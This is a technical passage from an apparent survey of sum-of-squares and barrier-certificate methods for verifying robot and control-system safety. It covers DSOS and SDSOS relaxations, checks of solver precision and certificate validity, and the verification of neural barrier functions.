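A second-order cone program requires the length of a vector to be no greater than a linear expression. Such programs are harder to solve than linear programs but much easier than semidefinite ones. A Gram matrix with 496 rows gives 122,760 small blocks. Each block appears in only three coefficient equations, so most entries in the solver's linear system are zero.

Parrilo's example from the first section shows the difference between the tests. Its Gram matrix has the rows

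(2, −λ, 1), (−λ, 5, 0), (1, 0, 2λ − 1)

and the SOS test succeeds for every λ between about 0.77 and 3. For diagonal dominance, the top row requires |λ| ≤ 1 and the bottom row λ ≥ 1, so only λ = 1 is left. It gives the decomposition

p = (x₁² − x₂²)² + (x₁² + x₁x₂)² + 4x₂⁴.

For the SDSOS test, we can split the entry 2 between two blocks. This works if λ²/5 + 1/(2λ − 1) ≤ 2, which gives the same range of λ as the full test.

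The SDSOS test does not always do so well. Ahmadi and Majumdar give the example

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² + a(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²).

For 0 < a < 1 this is a sum of squares, but it is not SDSOS, because the square of a three-term sum does not split into squares of two-term sums. If the coordinates are rotated so that one axis lies along x₁ + x₂ + x₃, the same function has a diagonal Gram matrix and passes even the DSOS test. Unlike the SOS test, the DSOS and SDSOS tests therefore depend on the coordinates.

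### The loss on pendulums

Majumdar and colleagues measured the loss on chains of one-metre rods balanced upright. Every joint except the lowest has a motor. They fixed a standard linear controller and its quadratic V and maximised only ρ, together with a quadratic multiplier L for which

(xᵀx)(V − ρ) + L·V̇

is nonnegative. This condition is enough if V̇ is negative close to the equilibrium. At any other state where V̇ = 0, the condition gives V ≥ ρ, so V̇ cannot reach zero inside the region V < ρ and must stay negative there. Since the problem is convex, any difference in ρ comes from the tests and not from an alternating search that got stuck.

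They also changed coordinates beforehand so that V and −V̇ are nearly diagonal near the equilibrium. The SOS times in the table are for MOSEK.

| States | SOS (s) | SDSOS (s) | DSOS (s) | ρ, SDSOS/SOS | ρ, DSOS/SOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 16.2 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 149 | 7.8 | 3.1 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 1,527 | 25.9 | 9.7 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
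| 14 | out of memory | 92.4 | 25.1 | – | – |
| 22 | out of memory | 1,276 | 823 | – | – |

Because V is quadratic, the region's width in any direction is proportional to √ρ, and its volume for 12 states is proportional to ρ⁶. With a ρ ratio of 0.79, the SDSOS region is 11% narrower than the SOS region and has only 24% of its volume. The DSOS region has 30% of the SOS region's width and less than a millionth of its volume. Majumdar and colleagues equate the ratio of ρ with the twelfth root of the volume ratio, although for a quadratic V it is the sixth root. If 0.79 is instead a ratio of widths, the SDSOS region has only 6% of the SOS region's volume.

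The loss can be much larger on other problems. In the sphere experiment with 25 variables, the SOS bound was exact at −3.71, while the SDSOS bound was −25.8. The pendulum figures therefore do not predict the loss on the humanoid, for which no SOS result exists.

### From the certificate to the robot

The only system tested on hardware was the Acrobot, a two-rod chain with a motor at the middle joint. Majumdar and colleagues searched for a V of degree eight and a cubic controller. Each round of the alternating search took 40 seconds with SDSOS and 148 with SOS. The certified regions were about the same size in the two slices they plot. In one slice the SDSOS region was slightly larger, which can happen because the search may end at different local results. DSOS gave very conservative regions. The SDSOS controller balanced the real machine in all 30 trials, which rules out failure rates above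 about 10% with 95% confidence.

The humanoid controller ran only in simulation. It brought the robot back to the balanced pose from a wide range of starting poses, but Majumdar and colleagues do not report the size of the certified region or whether it contains these poses. The program does not bound the Taylor expansion's error, which grows with distance from the balanced pose.

The certificate also proves stability, not safety. Nothing in the program describes a fall, a joint limit or a collision. For joint and torque limits the gap is easy to close, because V is quadratic and the controller linear. Write V = xᵀSx, and let the row vector k contain the gains of one motor, so that its torque is kx. The largest torque anywhere in the region V ≤ ρ is then

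√(ρ · kS⁻¹kᵀ).

An engineer can compute this for all 14 motors almost instantly and lower ρ until every torque is within its limit. The same formula gives the largest joint angles. With the smaller ρ, h = ρ − V is a barrier certificate for these limits within the Taylor model. Collisions between limbs are harder to handle because they depend on several joint angles at once.

*Fast Verification of Control Barrier Functions via Linear Programming* (2022) applies DSOS directly to safety, using it to check control barrier functions. *Verification of High-Order Control Barrier Functions by Computing Class K Functions* (2025) uses full SOS programs and warns that DSOS and SDSOS may fail on problems that SOS would solve, but still recommends them when higher degrees make the SOS program too computationally demanding. *Response to "Counterexample to global convergence of DSOS and SDSOS hierarchies"*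 (2017) presents DSOS and SDSOS as a way to handle problems too large for SOS, not as a general replacement for it.

### Winning back part of the loss

One remedy is to multiply the polynomial by a power of x₁² + … + xₙ² before the test, which does not change its sign. The polynomial

x₁⁴x₂² + x₂⁴x₃² + x₃⁴x₁² − 3x₁²x₂²x₃²

is nonnegative but not SOS. Multiplied once by x₁² + x₂² + x₃², it becomes DSOS, so a linear program can prove something that the ordinary SOS test cannot. The price is a higher degree. In the sphere experiment with 25 variables, one multiplication raised the SDSOS time from 9 to 539 seconds and improved the bound only from −25.8 to −23.1. Full SOS took twice as long and found the exact value. For the example with the three-term square, Ahmadi and Majumdar prove that no power is high enough.

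Ahmadi and Hall instead change coordinates repeatedly. After solving each linear program, they factor the resulting Gram matrix as UᵀU and search among the matrices UᵀQU with Q diagonally dominant. Setting Q to the identity matrix recovers the old solution, so the result never gets worse. The method cannot start if the first linear program has no solution.

A third option is to allow blocks that involve three monomials. This would handle the three-term square, but a Gram matrix with 496 rows has more than 20 million such blocks. Ahmadi and Majumdar suggest adding only the useful ones as the computation proceeds.

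### Machines made of loosely connected parts

Sparsity can shrink a program with a smaller loss if most variables do not interact. Suppose a degree-four polynomial has 30 variables in a row, and each appears in products only with its neighbours. The program can then use a separate six-row Gram matrix for each of the 29 neighbouring pairs, which gives 609 unknown entries in total instead of 123,256.

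For general patterns, the program treats the variables as points in a graph and connects any two that appear in a common term. It then adds connections until every loop of more than three points has one across it, which makes the graph chordal. Each largest group of mutually connected points gets its own Gram matrix. Ahmadi, Hall and colleagues explain in *Improving Efficiency and Scalability of Sum of Squares Optimization* (2017) that the gain depends on the largest group being small. The smaller matrices share variables, and Majumdar and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that the equations needed to keep them consistent can cancel the benefit.

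The survey's clearest control result is for sparse linear systems, where the search for a Lyapunov function became up to about 80 times faster when every group had fewer than 15 members.

One test on a network of nonlinear oscillators is to find the largest g for which an energy function is provably positive whenever every squared displacement stays below g. For 20 oscillators, full SOS reached g = 2.00 in 174 seconds and SDSOS reached 1.49 in one second. An earlier method by Anderson and Papachristodoulou, which removes monomials according to the network's structure, reached 1.8 for all network sizes. Full SOS ran out of memory above 25 oscillators, while SDSOS handled 50 in 47 seconds without using the network's structure. Majumdar and colleagues expect that combining SDSOS with Anderson and Papachristodoulou's method would scale even better.

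Barrier conditions tend to destroy sparsity. Suppose h is a sum of terms that each involve two neighbouring variables. If the multiplier λ₁ in the condition ḣ + λ₁h contains x₁, the product λ₁h couples x₁ to all the other variables, because λ₁ multiplies every term of h. A constant barrier rate λ₁ avoids this but is less flexible than a polynomial one.

Robots are also a poor fit, because moving one joint accelerates all the others. Zhao and colleagues' arm with 28 states was manageable because they treated its joints as independent, but the joints can't be separated that way in the equations of a balancing humanoid.

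### Symmetric machines

If a transformation such as a reflection leaves the whole program unchanged, it turns every solution into another solution. The program is convex, so the average of the two is a symmetric solution. The solver can therefore search only symmetric Gram matrices, which split into independent blocks.

How much this saves depends on the number of symmetries. If a polynomial of degree four in 30 variables keeps its value when all the variables change sign together, its Gram matrix splits into blocks of 466 and 30 rows, which saves little. If it keeps its value when any single variable changes sign, the largest block has only 31 rows. Few machines have that much symmetry. A standing humanoid has left-right symmetry, but it loses even that when it balances on its right toe.

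The averaging argument also fails when we search for a controller and a certificate together, because that problem is not convex. Dai and Permenter needed an asymmetric V to swing a pendulum up from rest, so a search limited to symmetric functions would have excluded the solution.

### Sampling points on a surface

Shen and Tedrake eliminate the multipliers. As in the pendulum test, they need to prove V ≥ ρ only at the states where V̇ = 0, apart from the equilibrium. Because a polynomial equation defines these states, they form what mathematicians call an algebraic variety, usually a curved surface. Instead of adding a multiplier times V̇, Shen and Tedrake compute random points on the surface and require

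(xᵀx)ᵏ(V − ρ) = zᵀQz

only at those points, where k is a chosen power.

A polynomial of limited degree has finitely many coefficients, so finitely many points determine it, just as two points determine a straight line. If the identity holds at enough random points on the surface, then with probability one it holds on the whole surface. Sampling also avoids the need to choose a multiplier degree. For example, a multiplier used to prove that x² − 1 ≤ 0 wherever x + 1 = 0 must be at least linear, whereas sampling only requires substituting x = −1.

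On a two-link arm with four states, the sampled program took 0.33 seconds and returned a larger region than the comparable program with multipliers, which took 218 seconds. Shen and Tedrake's largest example is a cart that carries a chain of nine rods, with a given controller and a given quadratic V. It took 723 seconds, with a Gram matrix of 465 rows. They count 29 states by including a sine and a cosine for every angle, but the machine has 20, ten positions and ten velocities.

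Sampling also removes the need for a Taylor expansion. The accelerations of such a chain solve a linear system whose matrix depends on the angles, and solving it symbolically produces very large formulas. Shen and Tedrake report that third-order expansion failed at four rods in SymPy and at five in MATLAB. In their method, the accelerations only have to satisfy the system numerically at each sample.

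However, the reported numbers of samples seem too small for the guarantee. In the nine-rod program, the surface V̇ = 0 has 19 dimensions, and 19 independent coordinates on it already have C(23, 4) = 8,855 monomials of degree four or less. The samples must distinguish all of these monomials to determine a polynomial on the surface, so the program needs at least 8,855 samples, but it used 1,390. By the same count, the two-link arm needs at least 165 samples, and its program used 118. Each missing sample is a missing constraint, so an error would make the certified region too large. Shen and Tedrake describe a rank test for whether the samples suffice, and it would reveal a shortage if it covered all products of two monomials in z. The method remains sound with more samples, but the programs become larger and slower than the reported ones.

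The idea suits barrier certificates because their central condition, ḣ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0, applies only on a surface. For a fixed h, a program could sample that boundary instead of using λ₁. Shen and Tedrake call this extension immediate. Chaubey and colleagues cite a 2023 conference paper in which Clark uses such sampling to verify and construct control barrier functions.

### Solvers without the dense matrix

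The 30 TB matrix for degree six in 30 variables comes from using an interior-point method. The problem's Gram matrix has 5,456 rows and fits into 240 MB, and first-order solvers need little more memory than that. Many use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which alternates between two simple steps, moving the unknowns towards satisfying the linear equations and replacing the Gram matrix's negative eigenvalues with zero.

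The linear step takes especially little computation for SOS programs. Each entry of Q contributes to exactly one coefficient of the polynomial, so the solver can correct each coefficient separately. Ahmadi and colleagues report times for finding lower bounds on random polynomials of degree four. With 20 variables, the ADMM solvers SOSADMM and CDCS took 2.4 and 4.7 seconds, while the interior-point solver SeDuMi took 1,807 seconds. SeDuMi is a slow baseline, since it was 16 times slower than MOSEK on the 12-state pendulum. SOSADMM's bounds were within 0.05% of SeDuMi's, but its solutions satisfy the equations only approximately, and a proof requires them to hold exactly.

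Graphics processors (GPUs) speed up the eigenvalue step. *GPU-accelerated semidefinite programming for causal games* (2026) compares a GPU version of ADMM with SCS, a standard first-order solver, on problems from quantum physics. The GPU version was slower on the small problems and about six times faster on the largest.

The largest problems are handled by solvers that never store the full matrix. They write it as RRᵀ, where R has as many rows as the matrix but only a few columns, and search for R. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) reports that one such solver, cuLoRADS, handled certain semidefinite programs with 170 million rows within minutes. Aguirre, Cifuentes and colleagues (2025) describe another in *A User Manual for cuHALLaR*. Their examples fill in missing matrix entries or find large sets of points in a graph with no edges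 between them.

None of these GPU examples is a control problem, and the low-rank solvers have an advantage only when the solution matrix can be factored with few columns, which need not be true of SOS programs. A theorem guarantees that a solvable semidefinite program with m equations has a solution whose factor has at most r columns, where r(r + 1)/2 ≤ m. For degree four in 30 variables, this bound is 304 columns for a matrix with 496 rows, which saves little. At degree six it is 1,973 columns for 5,456 rows. A certificate may need far fewer columns than the theorem allows, but an engineer cannot count on that before solving the program.

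## Solver answers that do not prove what they claim

A semidefinite solver works with numbers of limited precision and stops when its answer is close enough, so it can report an invalid certificate and lead an engineer to trust an unsafe set. A quick check after the computation can catch this error. When the solver reports that no certificate exists, that is often weak evidence that the system is unsafe, because a safe system may have no certificate of the form the program allows, and there is no general remedy for this.

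### A certified state that escapes

For ẋ = x + u with |u| ≤ 2, the largest safe set of the form x² ≤ c has c = 4. With the controller u = −x and the multiplier s = 1/4, the polynomial for the input limit is

(2 − sc) − x + sx² = 1 − x + x²/4 = (1 − x/2)².

Its Gram matrix has rows (1, −1/2) and (−1/2, 1/4). The determinant is zero, so one eigenvalue is zero. No other choice of s works at c = 4.

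Suppose the solver returns the same matrix and the same s, but c = 4.0004. The constant term of the polynomial is then 2 − c/4 = 0.9999, while the matrix gives 1. One coefficient equation is off by 0.0001, the termination tolerance that Ahmadi and colleagues set for the fast solvers SOSADMM and CDCS. A solver with this tolerance can accept the answer as a success.

The set x² ≤ 4.0004 extends to about x = 2.0001. From there, even full braking gives ẋ = x − 2 > 0, and the distance beyond 2 grows by a factor of e every second. The state reaches 3 after about nine seconds. A tolerance of 10⁻⁸ makes the initial excess 10,000 times smaller but only doubles the time to reach 3, to about 18 seconds.

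On a real machine, sensor noise would matter far more than an excess of 0.0001. Other wrong answers are not so close to the truth. Roux (2022), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, gives an example from program verification. A loop starts anywhere in a disc of radius 1.5, and each pass replaces x₁ with x₁x₂ and then x₂ with −x₁. The task is to find an invariant, a polynomial p that is nonnegative at the start and after every pass, much like a barrier certificate in discrete time. The optimisation returned

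p = 1 + 2.46x₁² + 2.46x₂² − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 5·10⁻⁷(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴)

without any warning. But the point (1.06, 1.06) lies in the starting disc, and three passes later the state is about (−1.59, 1.59), where p is about −2.4.

Roux also examined invariants that Adjé, Garoche and Magron published in 2015. He formally proved some of them, but one, a degree-six polynomial with 28 coefficients, was not an invariant of its program.

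### Where the errors come from

Besides rounding, Roux lists three other causes: the solver stops before it reaches an exact solution, the problem is badly conditioned, or the problem has no strictly feasible solution. Ordinary floating-point numbers carry about 16 significant digits, but *Synthesizing Invariants for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2023) puts the usual accuracy of semidefinite solvers at around 10⁻⁸ and notes that nothing guarantees this accuracy for SOS problems.

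The effect of such an error depends on how the variables are scaled. If a velocity v ranges up to 10, the monomial v¹² reaches 10¹², so an error of 10⁻⁸ in its coefficient can change the polynomial by 10,000. Dividing the velocity by 10 keeps every power at most 1. This rescaling also helps the solver, which loses digits when it combines very large and very small numbers in one matrix.

A program is strictly feasible if it has a solution whose Gram matrices have only positive eigenvalues. Any sufficiently small change to such a solution that respects the equations gives another solution. At c = 4, the example's only solution has a zero eigenvalue, so the program is not strictly feasible and any change to the solution violates a constraint. Maximising the certified set tends to cause this, because the solver enlarges the set until some Gram matrix has a zero eigenvalue.

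A zero of the polynomial has the same effect. If p vanishes at some point x\*, then z(x\*)ᵀQz(x\*) = 0 for every Gram matrix Q of p, so Q has a zero eigenvalue unless z(x\*) = 0. A Lyapunov condition always has such a zero, because V̇ is zero at the equilibrium. If the equilibrium is at the origin, leaving the constant monomial out of z removes the problem. Other zeros are harder to spot. Monniaux and Corbineau write that the search for certificates of polynomial inequalities is in general not strictly feasible, and that the numerical method then fails.

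The form of the program also determines which part of the answer is inexact. If the solver treats the entries of Q as unknowns, Q has no negative eigenvalue, but the coefficient equations hold only approximately. If the engineer instead solves the equations beforehand and leaves free parameters, such as λ in Parrilo's example, the equations hold exactly, but the matrix may have a slightly negative eigenvalue. *Strictly feasible sum-of-squares solutions*, a guide for the MATLAB modelling tool YALMIP, calls a certificate with such an eigenvalue theoretically useless. An answer with inexact equations can often be turned into a valid certificate.

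### Checking the answer afterwards

In *Validating numerical semidefinite programming solvers for polynomial invariants*, Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan (2017) studied how solvers fail on invariant problems. They found that existing tools for guaranteed semidefinite programming were often inadequate for these problems, and developed a check that looks for an exact solution near the computed one.

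Suppose that Q has N rows and that the coefficients of zᵀQz differ from those of p by at most δ. Then

p = zᵀ(Q + E)z

for some symmetric matrix E whose entries are at most δ in size. The absolute values in each row of E add up to at most Nδ, so adding E lowers the eigenvalues of Q by at most Nδ. If the smallest eigenvalue of Q is at least Nδ, then Q + E has no negative eigenvalue and p is a sum of squares. Nobody has to compute E. YALMIP's guide credits Löfberg (2009) with relating the smallest eigenvalue to the largest equation error in this way.

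The check has three steps:

1. Treat the computed coefficients of h, the controller and the multipliers as exact numbers, which makes p an exact polynomial. Make sure that each of its monomials is a product of two entries of z.
2. Bound δ using interval or rational arithmetic.
3. Confirm that Q − NδI has no negative eigenvalue, where I is the identity matrix.

The multipliers that must be SOS need the same check.

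At c = 4 the smallest eigenvalue is zero, so the example fails for any δ above zero. With c = 3.995 and the same s and error of 0.0001, the Gram matrix has the rows (1.00125, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.25), and its smallest eigenvalue is about 0.00025. This exceeds the 2 × 0.0001 = 0.0002 that the test requires, so the certificate is valid. It covers a slightly smaller range, with |x| up to 1.9987 instead of 2.

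For the last step, Roux uses a Cholesky decomposition, which writes a matrix as RᵀR. Because of rounding, the decomposition can succeed on a matrix with a slightly negative eigenvalue. Roux bounds this effect, and the check subtracts a further multiple of the identity to cover it. For a matrix with 496 rows and diagonal entries that average 1, this extra amount is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The main term, Nδ, is about 5 × 10⁻⁶ for δ = 10⁻⁸, so rounding during the check hardly matters. The decomposition takes about 40 million operations, which is negligible compared with solving the sum-of-squares program.

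Roux's proof of the rounding bound takes six pages on paper and about 5,100 lines in Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The result is ValidSDP, a library that proves polynomial inequalities within Rocq. The solver only supplies Q, so a solver error can make a proof attempt fail but cannot produce an incorrect proof. In *Numerical Computations and Proofs from Proof-Assistants to Aerospace Applications*, Roux (2025) shows ValidSDP proving in 0.46 seconds that a polynomial with more than 80 terms in three variables is nonnegative.

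### Padding

Solvers often return a matrix with too little margin for this check. The padding procedure therefore builds the margin into the program by requiring Q − NδI, instead of Q, to have no negative eigenvalue. The exact δ is known only after solving, but the solver stops when its equation error falls below a set limit, so the program can use that limit in place of δ. In the example, a limit of 0.0001 lowers the best c from 4 to about 3.996.

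*Sum-of-square optimization for verification* (Roux, 2018) reports results for this method on 168 numerical problems, many from control software. Roux and his co-workers added the method to the SMT solver Alt-Ergo. The table shows how many problems each version proved, with the established solver Z3 for comparison.

| Problems | Alt-Ergo alone | With nearby-solution check | With rounding to fractions | Z3 |
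|---|---|---|---|---|
| C programs (67) | 11 | 63 | 13 | 0 |
| Quadratic (67) | 13 | 67 | 15 | 25 |
| Flyspeck (20) | 1 | 19 | 3 | 9 |
| Global optimisation (14) | 2 | 14 | 5 | 13 |
| Total (168) | 27 | 163 | 36 | 47 |

So the numerical answers were nearly always good enough to lead to a proof, but these problems suit the method. On 6,549 problems from a standard collection for real arithmetic, the version with the nearby-solution check proved 4,015 and Z3 proved 5,355. Roux concludes that the method does not outperform symbolic solvers in general but solves problems that they cannot.

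The problems also involve proving a given property. A valid proof is harder to get when an engineer wants the largest possible certified set, because the optimum tends to have no margin. A simple fix is to find the largest c, reduce it slightly, and solve again without an objective.

### Rounding to fractions

Rounding can prove the case c = 4, which padding cannot. If the solver returns c = 4.00000004 and s = 0.25000001, the nearest simple fractions are 4 and 1/4, and they give the identity (1 − x/2)² exactly. Similarly, *Synthesizing Invariants for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* uses a continued fraction to turn 0.41667 into 5/12 and verifies the resulting invariant in Mathematica.

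Rounding must preserve the coefficient equations. In Parrilo's example, the Gram matrix entries must satisfy 2q₁₂ + q₃₃ = −1, and rounding them separately can violate this. Rounding the free parameter λ from 3.00000001 to 3 keeps every equation satisfied and removes the slightly negative eigenvalue. The method Roux describes tries coarse fractions before finer ones and tests the matrix exactly each time.

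That exact test takes the most computation. A singular matrix leaves no margin for rounding errors, so the program must calculate with fractions, whose numerators and denominators can become very long. Roux recommends trying the nearby-solution check first and looking for an exact solution only if the check fails and the problem is small. Solvers with unlimited precision avoid rounding, but *Synthesizing Invariant Clusters for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2019) notes that they also work only for small problems.

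Some programs have no rational solution, even when all the given numbers are whole numbers. For example, the matrices with rows (2, s), (s, 1) and (2s, 2), (2, s) are both free of negative eigenvalues only when s = √2. Any fraction close to √2 violates one of the two conditions.

*On Exact Polya and Putinar's Representations* (Magron and Safey El Din, 2018) describes a hybrid method for decomposing p when p has some margin. The method changes p slightly, computes an approximate decomposition of the changed polynomial with a high-precision solver, and uses the changed terms to absorb the remaining error. The result is a sum of squares with rational coefficients that equals p exactly. The running time is polynomial in the degree but exponential in the number of variables, so the method is better suited to systems with few variables, such as a pendulum, than to a humanoid robot.

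### Checks in control papers

Schonger and colleagues handle this problem with SMT solvers, as do Wooding and colleagues. Chaubey and colleagues recheck the vehicle and multirotor certificates to guard against errors in the alternating search. But the recheck uses semidefinite programs again, so its answer is also approximate and must pass the eigenvalue test before it counts as a proof.

Kordabad, Majumdar and Soudjani (2025), in *Sum-of-Squares Certificates for Almost-Sure Reachability of Stochastic Polynomial Systems*, certify that a random system reaches its target with probability one. They alternate between solving for two groups of unknowns until their conditions hold with a strictly positive slack. The test needs this kind of margin, but a slack of 10⁻⁷ proves nothing if the equation errors add up to 10⁻⁶.

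Roux's work is on control software. One of his examples proves a quadratic invariant for the code of a controller that has three internal variables and runs every 10 milliseconds. The same check would work for a barrier certificate if the engineer keeps the Gram matrices and all digits of the coefficients. Printing h to four decimal places changes the polynomial, so the proof for the unrounded one no longer applies.

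### Nonnegative polynomials that are not sums of squares

Even a perfectly accurate solver rejects some true inequalities. The standard example is Motzkin's polynomial,

M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

The Motzkin polynomial M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 is never negative, because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, x²y². But M is not a sum of squares (SOS). If one of the squared polynomials contained x³, the sum would have an x⁶ term, which M lacks and the other squares could not cancel. Similar arguments rule out every monomial except 1, xy, x²y and xy². Among these, only xy times itself gives x²y², so the coefficient of x²y² in the sum would have to be nonnegative, whereas in M it is −3.

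Adding a positive constant to M makes it strictly positive but leaves the coefficient at −3, so strict positivity on the whole plane is not enough for an SOS proof. On a disc, Putinar's theorem guarantees a proof for M plus any positive constant once the multipliers have a high enough degree. Feng, Gan and colleagues point out that barrier searches based on this theorem are limited by its Archimedean condition, which an unbounded region cannot meet.

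A small system shows what this means for a barrier search. Let x and y stay constant and let a third variable w obey ẇ = M(x, y). Since w never decreases, the set w ≥ 0 is safe, and h = w is a valid barrier function. The SOS program must show that

ḣ + λ₁h = M + λ₁w

is a sum of squares. Setting w = 0 leaves M, so the program fails for every polynomial λ₁ of every degree.

But h = (1 + x² + y²)w describes the same set, and for this function ḣ = (1 + x² + y²)M, which equals

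(x²y − y)² + (xy² − x)² + (x²y² − 1)² + ¼(xy³ − x³y)² + ¾(xy³ + x³y − 2xy)².

The proof now works with λ₁ = 0. So when the program rejects a particular h, the set may still be safe, and a different polynomial for the same set may pass. To find this proof, an engineer would have to raise the degree of h, not only the degree of the multipliers.

### A stable system without a polynomial Lyapunov function

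Raising the degree does not always help. Kordabad and colleagues warn that a search restricted to a fixed type of function can miss certificates outside it, and among the work they cite on this loss is a 2011 result by Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo. It concerns the system

ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y.

Every trajectory converges to the origin. The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² proves it, because

V̇ = −(x² + 2y² + x²y² + (x − xy)²) / (1 + x²)

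is negative everywhere else. But no polynomial of any degree can serve as a Lyapunov function on the whole plane.

The reason is that x can grow very large before it shrinks. From the point (k, k), the state reaches (eᵏ⁻¹, 1) after ln k seconds. For k = 10, x rises from 10 to about 8,100 in 2.3 seconds. A Lyapunov function must be smaller at the later point. If V is a polynomial, V(k, k) grows at most like a power of k, but V(eᵏ⁻¹, 1) grows exponentially if V(x, 1) depends on x, so V would be larger at the later point for large k. If V(x, 1) does not depend on x, starting from (k, αk) with a different positive α gives the same contradiction.

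The result rules out polynomial proofs of global stability for this system. It does not rule out proofs for a bounded region, or barrier certificates. For h = 1 − x² − y², for example,

ḣ − x²h = x²(1 − y)² + x⁴ + 2y²

which is SOS, so the unit disc is a certified set. Even some unbounded sets are easy: h = c − y² gives ḣ = 2y², which proves that a trajectory starting in the strip y² ≤ c stays there.

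### How to read "infeasible"

When a solver reports "infeasible", the result applies only to that semidefinite program, with its chosen polynomial degrees and fixed quantities. How much an engineer can conclude from the result depends on how the search ended.

| How the search ended | What follows | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| A convex program with fixed h has no solution | no proof of this form and degree exists for this h | higher degrees, another h |
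| An alternating search stops improving | only the last certificate is known to be valid | another starting point |
| A state violates the barrier condition for every allowed input | this h is not a valid barrier | another h |
| Every allowed input leads from a starting state to an unsafe state | the system is unsafe | a smaller starting set or a stronger actuator |

Numerical errors can affect the first row as well. At c = 4 a padded program has no solution, although (1 − x/2)² is a valid certificate. If a program has no strictly feasible solution, a tiny change in its data can decide whether a solution exists, so an "infeasible" result may reflect rounding more than the system. Detailleur and colleagues' search for a stable region ended with an "infeasible" result at the solver's tolerance. Solving again with rescaled variables or a slightly smaller set helps to show whether rounding is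 the cause.

The alternating search in the second row gives the weakest evidence. On ẋ = x + u, it stalled at c = 16/9, even though a certificate of the same degree exists for c = 4.

Proving that a system is unsafe takes an argument about its motion, like the one for ẋ = x + u beyond x = 2. Kordabad and colleagues give such an argument for a random system,

x⁺ = x + x²w

where w is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 at each step and the target is |x| < 2. They show that a state with |x| > 4 more than doubles at every step with probability at least e⁻², or about 14%, and so never reaches the target. Their method needs a function that grows without bound in every direction and does not increase on average far from the origin. Because of this escape, no such function exists, polynomial or otherwise. An SOS search would fail on this system too, but its failure alone would look the same as on a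 system that always reaches its target and merely lacks a certificate of low degree.

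## Neural barrier certificates on the same kind of problem

A neural network can replace the polynomial h. A common argument for doing so is that neural certificates scale where sum-of-squares programming does not. "Scale" could mean handling more states, non-polynomial dynamics or certified sets with complicated shapes, and the evidence differs for each.

The engineer first draws states at random and trains the network until h is negative at the unsafe samples and ḣ ≥ −αh at the samples with h ≥ 0. A verifier then has to prove these conditions for every state in the region.

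Only the second stage gives a guarantee. If 10,000 random states show no violation, up to 0.03% of the region may still violate the condition, at 95% confidence. Trajectories from a much larger part of the set could leave through those violating states. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 trained networks and found that seven were not valid certificates.

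The second stage also takes the most computation. The verifier has to cover a region whose volume grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and a larger network makes each part of the region harder to check. The condition on ḣ also contains the gradient of h. For a polynomial h, this is a polynomial of lower degree, but for a network it is a product of matrices, one per layer, whose entries change with the state.

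### Enclosing the network between linear functions

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. For each simplex, they replace everything nonlinear with linear bounds:

1. Each neuron's input stays within a known interval, where two straight lines enclose the activation function. Combining these lines with the weights, layer by layer, gives two linear functions of x that enclose h.
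2. Two more lines enclose the derivative of each activation function. The gradient multiplies such terms across layers. If a ≥ a₁ and b ≥ b₁, then (a − a₁)(b − b₁) ≥ 0, so ab ≥ a₁b + b₁a − a₁b₁. This step, called a McCormick relaxation, replaces a product with a linear bound.
3. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces f and g, and bounds on their second derivatives limit the error.
4. Another McCormick relaxation bounds the product of the gradient and the dynamics. The result is a linear function that never exceeds ḣ + αh under the best allowed input.

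A linear function on a simplex is smallest at a corner, so the verifier needs to evaluate only n + 1 corners for a system with n states. If the bounds are too loose to decide, it splits the simplex along its longest edge and tries again. Bounds in the opposite direction can prove a violation, which gives the engineer a counterexample for retraining.

Splitting works because the bounds tighten quickly as the pieces shrink. The two lines that bound tanh are up to 0.094 apart between 0 and 1, and up to 0.018 apart between 0 and 0.5. But halving a simplex in every direction produces 2ⁿ pieces for n states, which is 16 for four states and 8,192 for 13.

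The printed bound for the input term mistakenly combines the lower bound on ∇h · g with both input limits. If ∇h · g lies between −1 and 1 and |u| ≤ 10, the formula gives an input contribution of 10, even though the contribution is zero when ∇h · g is zero. The lower input limit has to be paired with the upper bound on ∇h · g. Only the two benchmarks with inputs depend on this formula, and the published code may differ from it.

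### Six networks with tanh activations

Vertovec and colleagues verified a network for each of six benchmarks with two to four states. They compared their verifier with dReal, an SMT solver that accepts functions such as tanh and sine.

| Hidden layers | Simplices examined | Time (s) | dReal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 | 635 |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 | 1,820 |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 | timeout |
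| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 144.7 | timeout |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,146.8 | not applicable |

The verifier succeeded on all six, with a large gain over dReal. Verification time depends on both the time per simplex and the number of simplices. The largest network took about 16 milliseconds per simplex, compared with about one for most of the others. The last row has an ordinary network but three million simplices, which suggests that it is the cart-pole, the only benchmark with four states.

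The proofs cover only states inside a box, and the formula contains no condition on its faces. For the cart-pole, the safe set limits only the cart's position, while the box ends at a pole angle of 30 degrees. Unless h is negative at that face, the pole can fall past 30 degrees and leave the region that the proof covers.

### ReLU networks and their linear pieces

A ReLU network h is linear on each of many polyhedral pieces, with a constant gradient on each piece. Where two pieces meet, the gradient jumps and ḣ is undefined. Ren and colleagues prove that one can ignore the jumps for a system without inputs, ẋ = f(x). The set h ≥ 0 is forward invariant exactly when each piece's gradient w satisfies w · f(x) ≥ 0 at every point of that piece where h = 0. An earlier exact condition also required a check for every combination of pieces that meet at a point, up to 2ᵏ − 1 combinations for k pieces.

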